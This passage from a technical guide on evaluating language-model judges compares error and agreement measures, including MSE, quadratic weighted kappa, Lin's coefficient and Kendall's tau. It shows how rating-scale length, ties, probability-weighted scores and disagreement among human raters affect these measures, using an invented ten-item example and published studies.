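The baseline has an unfair advantage over a real judge because it uses the mean of the ratings it is predicting. It can also predict 3.8, which is not on the scale. The best constant for judges that have to give whole numbers is 4, so Judge B's 0.80 is arguably the fairer comparison.

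The baseline also depends on the choice of items. If a researcher picked a set with equal numbers of items at each of the five levels, the baseline would be 2.0, and a judge's MSE of 1.0 would be half the baseline instead of above it. If a paper reports MSE without the variance of the human ratings, readers can't compare the judge with the baseline.

### Quadratic weighted kappa and Lin's coefficient

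Quadratic weighted kappa also compares MSE with a baseline, but the baseline is different for each judge. It is the MSE one would expect after shuffling the judge's own ratings at random among the items. *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) sets out the usual calculation, which starts from a cross-table like the one for counting pairs:

1. Count the items with each combination of human and judge rating.
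2. Make a second table of the counts to expect if the two sets of ratings were unrelated. Each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the number of items.
3. In both tables, multiply every count by the squared distance between the two levels, and add up the results.
4. Divide the first total by the second, and subtract the result from 1.

Dividing the first total by the number of items gives the MSE. Dividing the second by the same number gives the chance MSE, which is the average squared difference over every possible pairing of a judge's rating with a human one. Pairing at random makes the expected correlation zero. Setting r to 0 in the three-part formula and multiplying out then leaves three squares:

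kappa = 1 − MSE / (bias² + (judge spread)² + (human spread)²)

| | MSE | Chance MSE | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1.00 | 1.00 + 0.76 + 0.76 = 2.52 | 0.603 |
| Judge B | 0.80 | 0.04 + 0 + 0.76 = 0.80 | 0 |
| Judge C | 0.50 | 0.01 + 0.49 + 0.76 = 1.26 | 0.603 |

Judge B gave all ten items the same rating, so shuffling its ratings doesn't change its MSE, and it scores 0. This seems more useful than tau-b, which is undefined here. Judge A orders the items perfectly but with an offset, while Judge C orders them noisily with almost no offset. They still get exactly the same score, because Judge A's MSE and chance MSE are both twice Judge C's.

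The offset appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so its effect on kappa partly cancels out. If Judge A's ratings were two points too low instead of one (ignoring the scale's lower limit), its MSE would be 4.0, more than five times that of the constant baseline, but its kappa would still be 0.28.

Lin's concordance correlation coefficient gives the same three numbers. Its original paper, *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989), describes it as measuring how closely pairs of readings fall on the 45-degree line through the origin, where both readings are equal. NCSS's software manual *Lin's Concordance Correlation Coefficient* writes it as one minus the ratio of the expected squared difference to its value at zero correlation, which is the same as the kappa formula.

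Software can still give different answers for small samples. The example code in Penn State's *Concordance Correlation Coefficient for Measuring Agreement* divides by n − 1 when it calculates the variances, which would give Judge A 0.628 and Judge C 0.604. By default, the kappa function in Python's scikit-learn library ignores any level that neither side used, so if nobody gives a 2, it treats 1 and 3 as adjacent. Passing it the full list of levels prevents this.

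Kappa and MSE can rank judges differently because the chance MSE differs between judges. Judge B, for example, has a lower MSE than Judge A but a far lower kappa. Pandit and Schuller prove that Lin's coefficient and MSE can also disagree, and they derive the range of coefficients possible for a given MSE. A judge that always gave 3.8 would have an MSE of 0.76 and a coefficient of 0. A judge that doubled every item's distance from the human mean would have the same MSE but a coefficient of 0.80, if the scale had room for such ratings. For a fixed MSE, the coefficient is highest when the judge exaggerates the differences that people see and lowest when it shrinks them.

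Warrens (2012), in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, shows another way that MSE and quadratic weighted kappa can diverge. One of his examples has three cross-tables on a three-level scale, identical except that the number of items both raters put on the middle level is 0, 21 or 71. Exact agreement rises from 45% to 84%, yet kappa is 0.500 every time. The extra agreements lower the MSE from 0.76 to 0.22, but they lower the chance MSE in the same proportion, which leaves kappa unchanged. This happens when the scale has an odd number of levels and one rater's ratings are distributed symmetrically around the middle level. Human ratings that bunch near the top, as in the ten items, don't meet that condition.

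Warrens recommends linear weights instead, which replace MSE with MAE in both the numerator and the denominator. The linear version rises from 0.344 to 0.541 across the three tables. In the invented example, Judges A and C no longer tie, scoring 0.21 and 0.40. Judge A scores lower because it misses every item by one level, and linear weights penalize one-level misses more heavily, relative to larger misses, than quadratic weights do.

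*A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales* (de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2021) compared seven coefficients on simulated and real ratings. Pearson's correlation, Spearman's rank correlation, tau-b and one form of intraclass correlation led to the same conclusion in virtually all cases, and quadratic weighted kappa usually agreed with them. But the paper also shows algebraically that kappa stays close to Pearson's correlation and the intraclass correlation only if the two raters have similar means and variances. Judge A's mean is a point too low, so its kappa is 0.603 even though its correlation is 1.00.

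### Finding the cause in essay grades

Offsets of that size do occur. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared several open-weight models' grades for student essays with human grades. For its best model, Llama 3.1 70B, it reports kappa, bias and the spread of both sets of grades, but not MSE. Rearranging the kappa formula gives MSE and its three parts, but only approximately, because the published figures are averages over two portions of each dataset. Each row of the table uses whichever of the study's two prompts gave the higher kappa, except the content row, which uses the shorter prompt to match the other two traits.

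| What the model graded | Kappa | Constant baseline | MSE | Bias part | Spread part | Correlation part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 6) | 0.60 | 1.02 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Cohesion (1 to 5) | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Grammar (1 to 5) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 1.47 | 1.08 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Content (1 to 5) | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

For grammar, the MSE is three times the constant baseline, and nearly three quarters of it is bias, because the model graded about one point lower than people did. Without the bias, the MSE would be about 0.39, below the baseline of 0.48, so the model's ratings captured some of the differences in grammar that people saw. The implied correlation is about 0.50, much higher than the kappa of 0.20.

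For content, the bias is small and the MSE is barely below the baseline. The larger problem is that the model and the graders often disagreed about which essays had better content. The model's grades also varied less than people's on nearly every trait, which Kucia and colleagues suggest could explain low agreement where bias is small. For content, this difference in spread accounts for less than a tenth of the MSE. Giving the model the same spread as the human graders, with the same correlation, would only raise kappa from 0.39 to about 0.42.

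### The best rating depends on the measure

A judge is often unsure between several ratings, and the one it should give depends on how someone will score it. Suppose a judge puts a probability of 0.45 on 5, 0.35 on 4 and 0.20 on 1, perhaps because an answer is excellent unless one doubtful claim turns out to be false. Suppose too that these probabilities are accurate, so that people would give such answers a 5 in 45% of cases, and so on. The expected penalties are:

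| Rating given | Squared error | Absolute error | Chance of not matching exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.85 (the mean) | **2.23** | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 4 (the median) | 2.25 | **1.05** | 0.65 |
| 5 (the mode, or most likely rating) | 3.55 | 1.15 | **0.55** |

The mean minimises squared error because the deviations above and below it balance. The median minimises absolute error because moving away from it takes the rating further from at least half of the probability. If only exact matches count, the best choice is the most likely rating. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) makes the first two points about disease forecasts. It also describes a case in which a naive method beat a statistical model's forecasts on absolute error, and notes that those forecasts were optimal only for squared error.

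The same thing can happen to a language model judge. In this example, the model's most likely answer is 5, and using it gives an expected squared error more than 50% higher than using the mean. Rounding the mean to 4 barely increases the error. A researcher who plans to report MSE should therefore average the ratings, weighted by the model's probabilities, where those are available.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the mean did better than the mode in 92 of 120 cases. The study measured accuracy, so the theory about squared error can't fully explain the result. The mean also separates items with the same most likely rating, which may be part of the explanation.

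The example also shows why the ratings of an uncertain judge with a low MSE tend to be less spread out than human ratings. Averaging pulls uncertain ratings towards the middle of the scale, as we would expect from the calculation of Judge C's best spread.

### If the steps are not equal

MSE assumes that the steps between adjacent levels are equal, as do MAE, the three parts of MSE and quadratic weighted kappa. On an ordinal scale, the numbers assigned to the levels may therefore determine which judge scores better. For example, one judge gives a 4 to a single item that people rated 5, another gives a 3 to two items that people rated 2, and both match the human ratings on every other item. With equal steps, their squared errors add up to 1 and 2, so the first judge is better. If the step from 4 to 5 is really as wide as three ordinary steps, they add up to 9 and 2, and the second judge is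 better. The order changes once the top step is more than about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) as wide as the others, or more than twice as wide with MAE.

Stevens, whose classification of scales led to the objection, conceded in 1946 that treating ordinal numbers this way often leads to fruitful results. Geoff Norman went further in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics* (2010), arguing that ordinary methods such as Pearson's correlation are robust enough for rating-scale data. Part of his evidence was that Pearson's correlation and a rank correlation were almost the same on real questionnaires.

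Pearson's and Spearman's correlations are also close for Judge C, at 0.623 and 0.618 respectively. Doubling the gap between the top two ratings more than doubles Judge C's MSE but lowers its Pearson's correlation only slightly. Norman's argument is convincing for correlations, but it gives much less support to interpreting an MSE as a distance.

Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke were more pessimistic in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018). Using simulated and real ratings, they showed that comparing average ratings can miss real differences, produce false ones, and put two groups in the wrong order. They recommend models that estimate the boundaries between levels on an underlying continuous scale. These models also require an assumption, usually that the underlying quality follows a normal distribution.

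Such a reversal can happen even with the ten items. Judge B's constant 4 is 0.2 above the human mean, so it looks slightly lenient. If the top step is twice as wide as the others, the human mean is also 4 and Judge B has no bias. If the top step is three times as wide, the human mean is 4.2 and Judge B looks harsh. Judge A is harsh under any spacing because it gives every item a lower level than people do.

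So the objection matters only for some comparisons. When all the misses are of one level, you can check which by counting the misses that cross each step. Judge A has one miss between 1 and 2, two between 2 and 3, five between 3 and 4, and two between 4 and 5. Judge C has none, one, two and two. Judge C has no more misses than Judge A at any step, so its MSE is lower however wide the steps are. The judge that missed the 5 and the judge that missed the 2s each have more misses than the other at some step, so which of them has the lower MSE depends on how wide the steps are.

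When misses are larger, the simplest test is to recalculate MSE twice, once with the top step doubled and once with the bottom step doubled. For the ten items, doubling the top step raises the constant baseline to 1.4. Judge A is still worse than the baseline, Judge C is still better, and Judge B now equals it.

Another option is to tell raters to treat the steps as equal. One of the prompts that Kucia and colleagues used states that the distance between grades "should be considered equal". This makes the intended scale clear, but a low MSE doesn't show that a model or a person followed the instruction. A model and a human grader can agree on every essay while both make the step from 5 to 6 much harder to earn than the step from 2 to 3.

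## How the number of rating levels changes both measures

A judge whose opinions of the items stay the same will still get different values of tau and MSE depending on whether it answers with pass or fail, a rating from 1 to 5, or a score from 0 to 100. Short scales produce more ties, which limit the values that some versions of tau can reach. Longer scales allow larger errors, which raise MSE. A tau-a of 0.5 or an MSE of 1.0 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale and how much of it the raters used.

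### The highest tau a perfect judge can reach

If people spread a large number of items evenly over K levels, the two items in a pair have a 1/K chance of getting the same rating, so people tie 1/K of all pairs. Those pairs add nothing to tau-a, so a judge that orders all the others correctly has a tau-a of 1 − 1/K, which is 0.80 for five levels and 0.50 for two.

The highest possible tau-b depends on the judge's ties as well. A judge that ties exactly the pairs people tied can still reach 1, but a judge that gives decimal scores may never tie anything. As shares of all pairs, its concordant pairs are then 1 − 1/K, the pairs that only people tied are 1/K, and every other count is zero. Putting these into the formula gives

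tau-b = (1 − 1/K) / √(1 × (1 − 1/K)) = √(1 − 1/K)

When human ratings are spread evenly across the levels and a judge's decimal scores have no ties, the highest tau-b the judge can get is about 0.89 for five levels and 0.71 for two. The judge can therefore order every item correctly and still get a lower tau-b than a judge that gives whole numbers and makes a few mistakes.

People rarely use all the levels equally. In a large sample, the share of tied pairs is the sum of the squared shares of items at each level. In the ten-item example, 10%, 20%, 50% and 20% of the items have human ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a large sample with the same proportions would have a tie share of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.34. (Among the ten items it is only 0.27, because an item can't form a pair with itself.) One divided by the tie share is called the effective number of levels, which is the number of equally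 used levels that would produce the same share of ties.

| Human ratings | Tie share | Effective levels | Highest tau-a | Highest tau-b if the judge never ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 levels, used equally | 0.10 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5 levels, used equally | 0.20 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 5 levels, used as in the example | 0.34 | 2.9 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 2 levels, used equally | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
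| 5 levels, 86% of items on the top one | at least 0.74 | at most 1.4 | at most 0.26 | at most 0.51 |

The last row has the same skew as the fluency ratings in SummEval, where the median expert rating for a news summary was usually 5. With that skew, a tau-a of 0.2 would be close to the maximum, although it would be a poor result on evenly spread ratings.

### What grouping does to an imperfect judge

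These ceilings apply to a judge that makes no mistakes. *The Effect of Category Choice on Some Ordinal Measures of Association* (Agresti, 1976) examines imperfect agreement. Agresti started with two normally distributed variables, which we can think of as two raters' opinions before they pick a level. He divided the variables into two to ten levels in 226 different ways and calculated the coefficients each time. Here are some results for a correlation of 0.5. The tau-a values in the last four rows follow from Agresti's tau-b values and the tie shares.

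| How the two raters group their opinions | tau-a | tau-b | gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two levels, both raters pass half the items | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Two levels, both pass 90% | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Two levels, one passes 90% and the other 10% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Five equally used levels | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Ten equally used levels | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

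The underlying opinions are the same in every row. Tau-a falls whenever ties increase, while gamma rises because it leaves out tied pairs. Tau-b stays fairly close to the ungrouped value if both raters use the levels similarly and reasonably evenly. Across all 226 groupings, its typical (root mean square) distance from the ungrouped value was 0.05, compared with 0.08 for tau-c and 0.25 for gamma, so Agresti recommended tau-b.

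The fourth row shows how different pass marks can lower tau-b. If a strict judge passes 10% of the items and lenient people pass 90%, tau-b is only 0.10, and it could not exceed 0.11 even if they agreed completely on the order of the items. Grouping ratings can therefore make a difference in severity, which normally doesn't affect tau, look like a disagreement about order.

Having fewer rating levels also makes an existing association harder to detect. Agresti calculated that, for a correlation of 0.5, a test for any association needs 2.63 times as many items when both raters split them into two equal halves as it does without grouping. It needs about 1.3 times as many with four equally used levels and about 1.1 times as many with ten. If both raters give pass or fail ratings and pass 90% of the items, it needs more than 10 times as many. These figures assume normally distributed opinions,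 which real opinions about text may not be, but most of the loss clearly comes from having very few levels or hardly using some of them.

### Longer scales and larger errors

If ratings are spread evenly over K levels, their variance is (K² − 1)/12. If two raters both rate this way and independently of each other, their variances add, so their expected squared difference is (K² − 1)/6. This is 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 16.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. An MSE of 2 is therefore half of what unrelated ratings would produce on the 5-point scale, and about an eighth on the 10-point scale.

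The usual correction is to divide MSE by the squared range of the scale. The range is the highest possible rating minus the lowest, so a scale from 1 to 5 has a range of 4. For MAE and RMSE, the divisor is the range itself. The result is 0 if all the ratings match and 1 if the judge's and people's ratings are at opposite ends of the scale every time.

| Scale | Expected MSE of unrelated, evenly spread ratings | Squared range | Normalised MSE |
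|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail (0 or 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 to 5 | 4.0 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 10 | 16.5 | 81 | 0.20 |
| 0 to 100 | 1,700 | 10,000 | 0.17 |

Normalising makes errors on scales of different lengths far more similar but not equal, since random ratings still have a higher normalised error on a short scale. It also doesn't account for how much of the range people used. The constant baseline, which is the variance of the human ratings, reflects this, so it is worth reporting next to a normalised error.

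Rounding also adds some error. If a judge's opinion can fall anywhere between two levels and the judge reports the nearest one, the rounding error is spread evenly from −0.5 to +0.5, and its average square is 1/12, or about 0.08. People who round in the same way add another 1/12. Together that would be a third of Judge C's MSE of 0.5.

This approximation works best when opinions vary over several levels. Rounding can also remove error, for example when opinions of 3.9 and 4.1 both become 4. On a scale from 1 to 10, each rater's rounding still adds 1/12 of a squared point, but this falls from 0.005 to 0.001 as a share of the squared range.

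### Turning five levels into pass or fail

People sometimes convert 1-to-5 ratings to pass or fail. Suppose a 4 or 5 is a pass in the ten-item example. The human raters and Judge C then each pass seven items, but they disagree about items 3 and 5. There are 12 concordant pairs and one discordant pair, so tau-a is 11/45. The human raters and the judge each tie 24 of the 45 pairs, so tau-b is 11/21.

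| | tau-b, five levels | tau-b, pass or fail | tau-a, five levels | tau-a, pass or fail | Normalised MSE, five levels | Normalised MSE, pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Judge B | undefined | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Judge C | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

Judge C's tau-b hardly changes, while its tau-a drops by well over a third and its normalised MSE becomes more than six times as large. The rise in MSE doesn't mean that Judge C has become six times worse, because the two scales count the same misses differently. On five levels, each of its five one-level misses counts as 1/16 of the largest possible squared error. After the reduction, three of the misses no longer count because they don't cross the pass mark, but each of the other two counts as the largest possible error. Judge C does lose most of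 its advantage over the constant baseline. Its MSE was 34% below the baseline on five levels and is only 5% below it after the reduction (0.20 against 0.21).

Judge A is an example of Agresti's problem with pass marks. It put all ten items in the same order as people did, but it rated each one a point too low, so it passed only two of the seven items that people passed. Its tau-b falls from 1.00 to 0.33 when calculated on these verdicts. With a pass mark of 3 for Judge A and 4 for people, it would be 1.00 again. It is therefore safer to calculate tau on the original ratings, unless the verdicts are what people will use.

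### How many levels judges use

A longer scale reduces ties only if the judge uses the extra levels. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Format is the Filter* with 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts. Three language models judged each response in five formats: accept or reject, a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a comparison with one fixed response to the same prompt, and a tournament that compared every response to a prompt with every other. The study used GPT-4 scores as the reference, not human ratings, so the results describe agreement between models.

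The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores between 0 and 100, and between 75% and almost 100% of their scores were multiples of five. One judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used only four scores (85, 75, 45 and 65) for 70% of its ratings. Scores tied as often as they would on a scale with 7 to 10 equally used levels, depending on the judge. The equivalent for the scale from 1 to 5 was 3.3 to 4.2 levels, so offering twenty times as many levels gave only two to three times the resolution.

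Gondara and colleagues also found that tau-b was misleading about which format was best. The table shows DeepSeek's results for the three formats in which it judged one response at a time. Both versions of tau compare responses to the same prompt. The last column shows how often the judge's top response was also the top response in the reference.

| Format | Effective levels | tau-b | tau-a | Same top choice |
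|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2.0 | 0.548 | 0.222 | 50.5% |
| 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 0.527 | 0.344 | 58.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 7.0 | 0.515 | 0.384 | 60.7% |

Accept or reject ranked first by tau-b but last by tau-a and by top choice. Picking a response at random would match the reference's top choice 35.7% of the time. The pattern was similar for the second judge, except that accept or reject ranked second by tau-b. The third judge agreed less with the reference in every format, and it did even worse in the two comparison formats than in accept or reject. Its preference for one position hurt its results in those two formats. In the tournament, it chose the first of four listed responses 67.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

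A small example shows how the ranking can reverse. Suppose the reference order of three responses is a, b, c, and the judge accepts a and b but rejects c. Two pairs are concordant and the judge ties the third, so tau-a is 2/3 ≈ 0.67 and tau-b is 2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82. But someone using the judge's ratings to pick the best response has to choose between a and b at random and will be wrong half the time. In the experiment, the binary format produced a tie for first place on 77% to 78% of prompts.

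Agresti's support for tau-b is compatible with this result. Agresti wanted a coefficient that recovers the association between two underlying opinions after grouping has hidden part of it, and tau-b does this quite well. Gondara and colleagues wanted to know how useful the grouped ratings are to someone who must choose using only those ratings. Ties make the ratings less useful for that purpose, and tau-b penalises them too little. Somers' D with the human ratings as the reference avoids this problem, because it penalises a judge's extra ties but can still reach 1 when the human scale is coarse.

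The differences between formats in the table may matter less in practice than they appear to. Gondara and colleagues trained 66 small models on data chosen using DeepSeek's judgments. Four models then evaluated the trained models, and no format beat another according to more than one evaluator. However, the experiment was too small to rule out modest differences, and the accept-or-reject format usually did slightly worse.

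*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found even more ties in a study of 5,000 prompts. GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of pairs of comparable responses to the same prompt tied. That corresponds to about 1.5 equally used levels, far fewer than the 7 to 10 above, partly because Gondara and colleagues counted ties over the whole pool, which mixes good and bad responses to different prompts. Responses to one prompt are more alike, so the effective number of levels should be calculated from the pairs that the judge has to tell apart.

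In many of these ties, GPT-5 did prefer one response. Landesberg took pairs that were tied in GPT-5's ratings but not in the reference, and asked GPT-5 to compare the two responses directly. It chose one in 97.9% of cases, and its accuracy was 78.5%.

Most of the benefit of adding rating levels seems to come from moving from very few to a moderate number. In *Likert or Not*, Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate how relevant documents were to a search query on scales of different lengths, then sorted the documents by rating. They measured the quality of the top ten results with NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to relevant documents near the top. The average over their ten public datasets was 0.527 with two levels, 0.558 with three, 0.568 with five, 0.574 with seven and 0.571 with eleven. The ceiling of 1 − 1/K also rises quickly at first and then flattens. An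 exception was Touché, a dataset of arguments about controversial questions, where NDCG fell from 0.427 with two levels to 0.359 with eleven.

### Comparing scales with human raters

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models rate 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. All raters could give fractions on every scale, so the experiment tested the effect of the scale's endpoints more than the effect of the number of levels. Li and colleagues compared the average model rating of each item with the average human rating, using an absolute-agreement ICC and MAE divided by the range.

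| Scale | ICC (higher is better) | Normalised MAE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, but its lead of 0.013 over the 0–100 scale is too small to rely on. With 150 independent items, a rough 95% interval around an ICC of 0.853 would run from 0.80 to 0.89, which also includes the result for the 0–10 scale. However, the same people rated the same items on all three scales, so the differences between scales are more precise than separate intervals suggest.

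Li and colleagues also had two models repeat their ratings at four temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. On the scale from 0 to 100, the ICC for Gemini 2.5 Flash ranged from 0.704 to 0.784, a larger difference than the largest gap between scales in the table.

The evidence that 0 to 10 was the weakest scale is somewhat better. It had the lowest ICC on five of the six benchmarks and for five of the six models, but the highest on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. On this evidence, 0 to 5 is a reasonable choice for a new rubric, but an existing study doesn't need to be redone because it used 0 to 100.

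On the scale from 0 to 5, the normalised MAE was 0.100 for the SummEval summaries and 0.102 for STS-B, a benchmark in which raters decide how similar two sentences are. The average error was about half a point on both benchmarks, but the ICC was 0.58 for SummEval and 0.91 for STS-B.

An ICC is roughly the variance between items divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. An ICC of 0.91 means the variance between items is about ten times the error variance, while 0.58 means it is only about 1.4 times. If the error variance was the same on both benchmarks, which similar MAEs suggest but don't prove, the STS-B items differed from each other about 2.6 times as much as the summaries did. Half a point is a small error when some sentence pairs deserve a 0 and others a 5, but it can easily reverse the order of two summaries that both deserve about a 4.

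The same thing happens if we remove the items with the lowest and highest human ratings (items 1, 9 and 10) from the invented example:

| Judge C | All ten items | Items 2 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Constant baseline | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| tau-b | 0.56 | 0.34 |

Judge C's ratings haven't changed, and its MSE is slightly lower. But the remaining human ratings are all 3 or 4, so its errors are now large compared with the differences it is supposed to detect. A tau or an ICC from a varied set of items is therefore hard to compare with one from a set of uniformly good answers, even if both use the same scale.

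### Removing ties with probability-weighted scores

A judge can also produce finer scores without a longer scale. If researchers average the levels, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them, and don't round the result, two responses almost never tie. In an example from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, a model's most likely rating for both of two short stories is 5, but the weighted averages are 3.84 and 3.31. *TrustJudge* (2025) states as a theorem that different sets of probabilities can have the same most likely rating, and that the weighted average can distinguish them. It can't always do so, because a judge that is certain of a 3 and one that is split equally between 1 and 5 both average 3.

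The ties this removes are common. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models rate pairs of responses, one response at a time. Depending on the model, 42% to 69% of the pairs tied on a scale from 1 to 5, and 23% to 48% tied on a scale from 1 to 10. *IdeaReward* (2026), which tests judges of research ideas, found that judges restricted to whole numbers often tied on more than 40% to 60% of pairs, while models trained to give decimal scores tied far less often.

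Asking for more levels is a less reliable way to reduce ties. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference*, GPT-4o's most likely rating produced ties on 17% of pairs with nine levels and 20% with 99, because its probabilities concentrated on multiples of five. When the researchers instead rounded the weighted average to a whole number, ties fell from 16% with nine levels to 3% with 99. On the pairs that tied under the most likely rating with nine levels, the weighted average favoured the better response 72% of the time.

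Better separation doesn't guarantee better agreement with people on every measure. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared weighted scores with most likely ratings from a Qwen3 model. Weighted scores agreed with human preferences slightly more often (62.7% against 60.4%), but their rank correlation with human judgments was lower (0.67 against 0.70). Girrbach and colleagues found that weighted scores usually matched or beat ordinary ratings on a 10-point scale. Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, failed completely because it didn't follow the instruction to answer with only a number.

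The method also works less well if the model explains its reasoning before it gives a rating. After an explanation, the model usually puts nearly all the probability on one level, so the weighted score is close to a whole number. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference*, the weighted scores of Llama 3.1 8B identified the better response 79.3% of the time without an explanation and 72.7% with one. For GPT-4o, accuracy fell only from 88.0% to 87.4%.

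Access to the probabilities can be another obstacle. In that study, OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens (words or parts of words), which covered about 90% of the probability on a 99-level scale. If a provider returns no probabilities, averaging the ratings from several runs is a slower substitute. Averaging ten runs on a scale from 1 to 5 gives scores in steps of 0.1.

Weighted scores remove the judge's share of the rounding error, which should lower MSE if the probabilities are reasonably accurate. But they may also lower tau-b, which can't exceed 0.89 for a judge that never ties when people use five levels equally. A switch from whole ratings to weighted scores may therefore look harmful under tau-b when only the ties have changed, so Somers' D or tau-a is better for comparing the two.

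Weighting also makes tau depend on the spacing of the levels. Suppose a judge is certain that one answer deserves a 4, and gives another a 55% chance of a 3 and a 45% chance of a 5. The second answer's weighted score is 3.9, so it ranks below the first. If the step from 4 to 5 were twice as wide as the others, the top level would count as 6, and the second answer would score 4.35 and rank above the first.

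## Human disagreement and the best score a judge can reach

The ten items have had one human rating each so far, but most studies collect several ratings per item, and people often disagree. Suppose that three people rated the ten items and that the human reference is the mean of their ratings:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
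| Rater 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rater 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The means equal the earlier human ratings, so Judge C still has a tau-b of 0.56 and an MSE of 0.5. But the raters agree on only four items, and three other raters would probably have produced slightly different means. Part of Judge C's error therefore comes from the choice of raters, and even an ideal judge would not get a perfect score.

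### Building the human reference

The cheapest reference is a single rater, but the result then depends heavily on who that is:

| Reference | Judge C's tau-b | Judge C's MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| Rater 2 | 0.58 | 0.6 |
| Rater 3 | 0.09 | 1.4 |
| Mean of all three | 0.56 | 0.5 |

The mean of the human ratings is the natural choice for MSE because it averages out some of the raters' individual deviations. It also breaks ties between items. The mean of three ratings from 1 to 5 can take 13 values, so two items that most raters put on the same level may still differ by a third of a point. A judge that gives whole numbers can't reproduce such small differences, so its highest possible tau-b drops below 1.

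With an odd number of raters, the median is always one of the five levels. It keeps more ties than the mean and uses only the order of the levels, so it suits tau better. However, it discards information, since ratings of 1, 3, 3 and of 3, 3, 5 both have a median of 3. It is also a noisier target for MSE. If ratings of an item follow a normal distribution, the median of three ratings has about 35% more variance than their mean.

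A majority vote treats the levels as unordered categories and gives no result when all the raters differ, as they do on six of the ten items. Researchers must then use another rule to choose a rating, or drop the items. Dropping them usually makes the judge look better. On the four remaining items, Judge C's tau-b rises to 0.80 and its MSE falls to 0.25. Those results apply to items that people find easy to rate, so a paper that drops the others should report how many it dropped.

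If a judge rates each item several times, researchers must also choose how to combine its ratings. Elangovan and colleagues collected 20 ratings per summary from Claude 3 Sonnet. On summaries whose relevance all three experts rated identically, the model's rank correlation with the experts was 0.49 using medians and 0.60 using means. The experts' mean and median are the same on those summaries, so the whole increase came from using the mean of the model's ratings instead of the median.

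### The noise floor for MSE

The long-run human mean is the average rating an item would get from a very large number of similar raters. We can't observe it, but we can estimate how far a judge's ratings are from it.

1. The judge's error against the panel is its distance from the long-run mean, minus the panel's distance from the long-run mean.
2. Squaring this gives the square of each distance and a product of the two. The product averages out to zero if the panel's deviations are unrelated to the judge's errors.
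3. The panel's squared distance averages the within-item variance divided by the number of raters, k, if the raters deviate independently of each other.

This gives:

MSE against the mean of k raters = MSE against the long-run human mean + within-item variance / k

The within-item variance measures how much individual ratings of the same item differ, averaged over the items. Each item's variance has to be calculated with a divisor of k − 1. Six of the ten items have a variance of 1 and four have a variance of 0, so the average is 0.6. Judge C's estimated MSE against the long-run mean is therefore 0.5 − 0.6/3 = 0.3. Only this 0.3 is due to the judge's own bias, spread and imperfect correlation.

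The other 0.2 is the noise floor, the MSE to expect from a judge that always gives exactly the long-run mean. It would be 0.6 with one rater and 0.1 with six. The constant baseline's MSE includes the same noise. After subtracting 0.2 from both, Judge C's error is nearly 50% lower than the baseline's (0.3 against 0.56), compared with 34% lower before.

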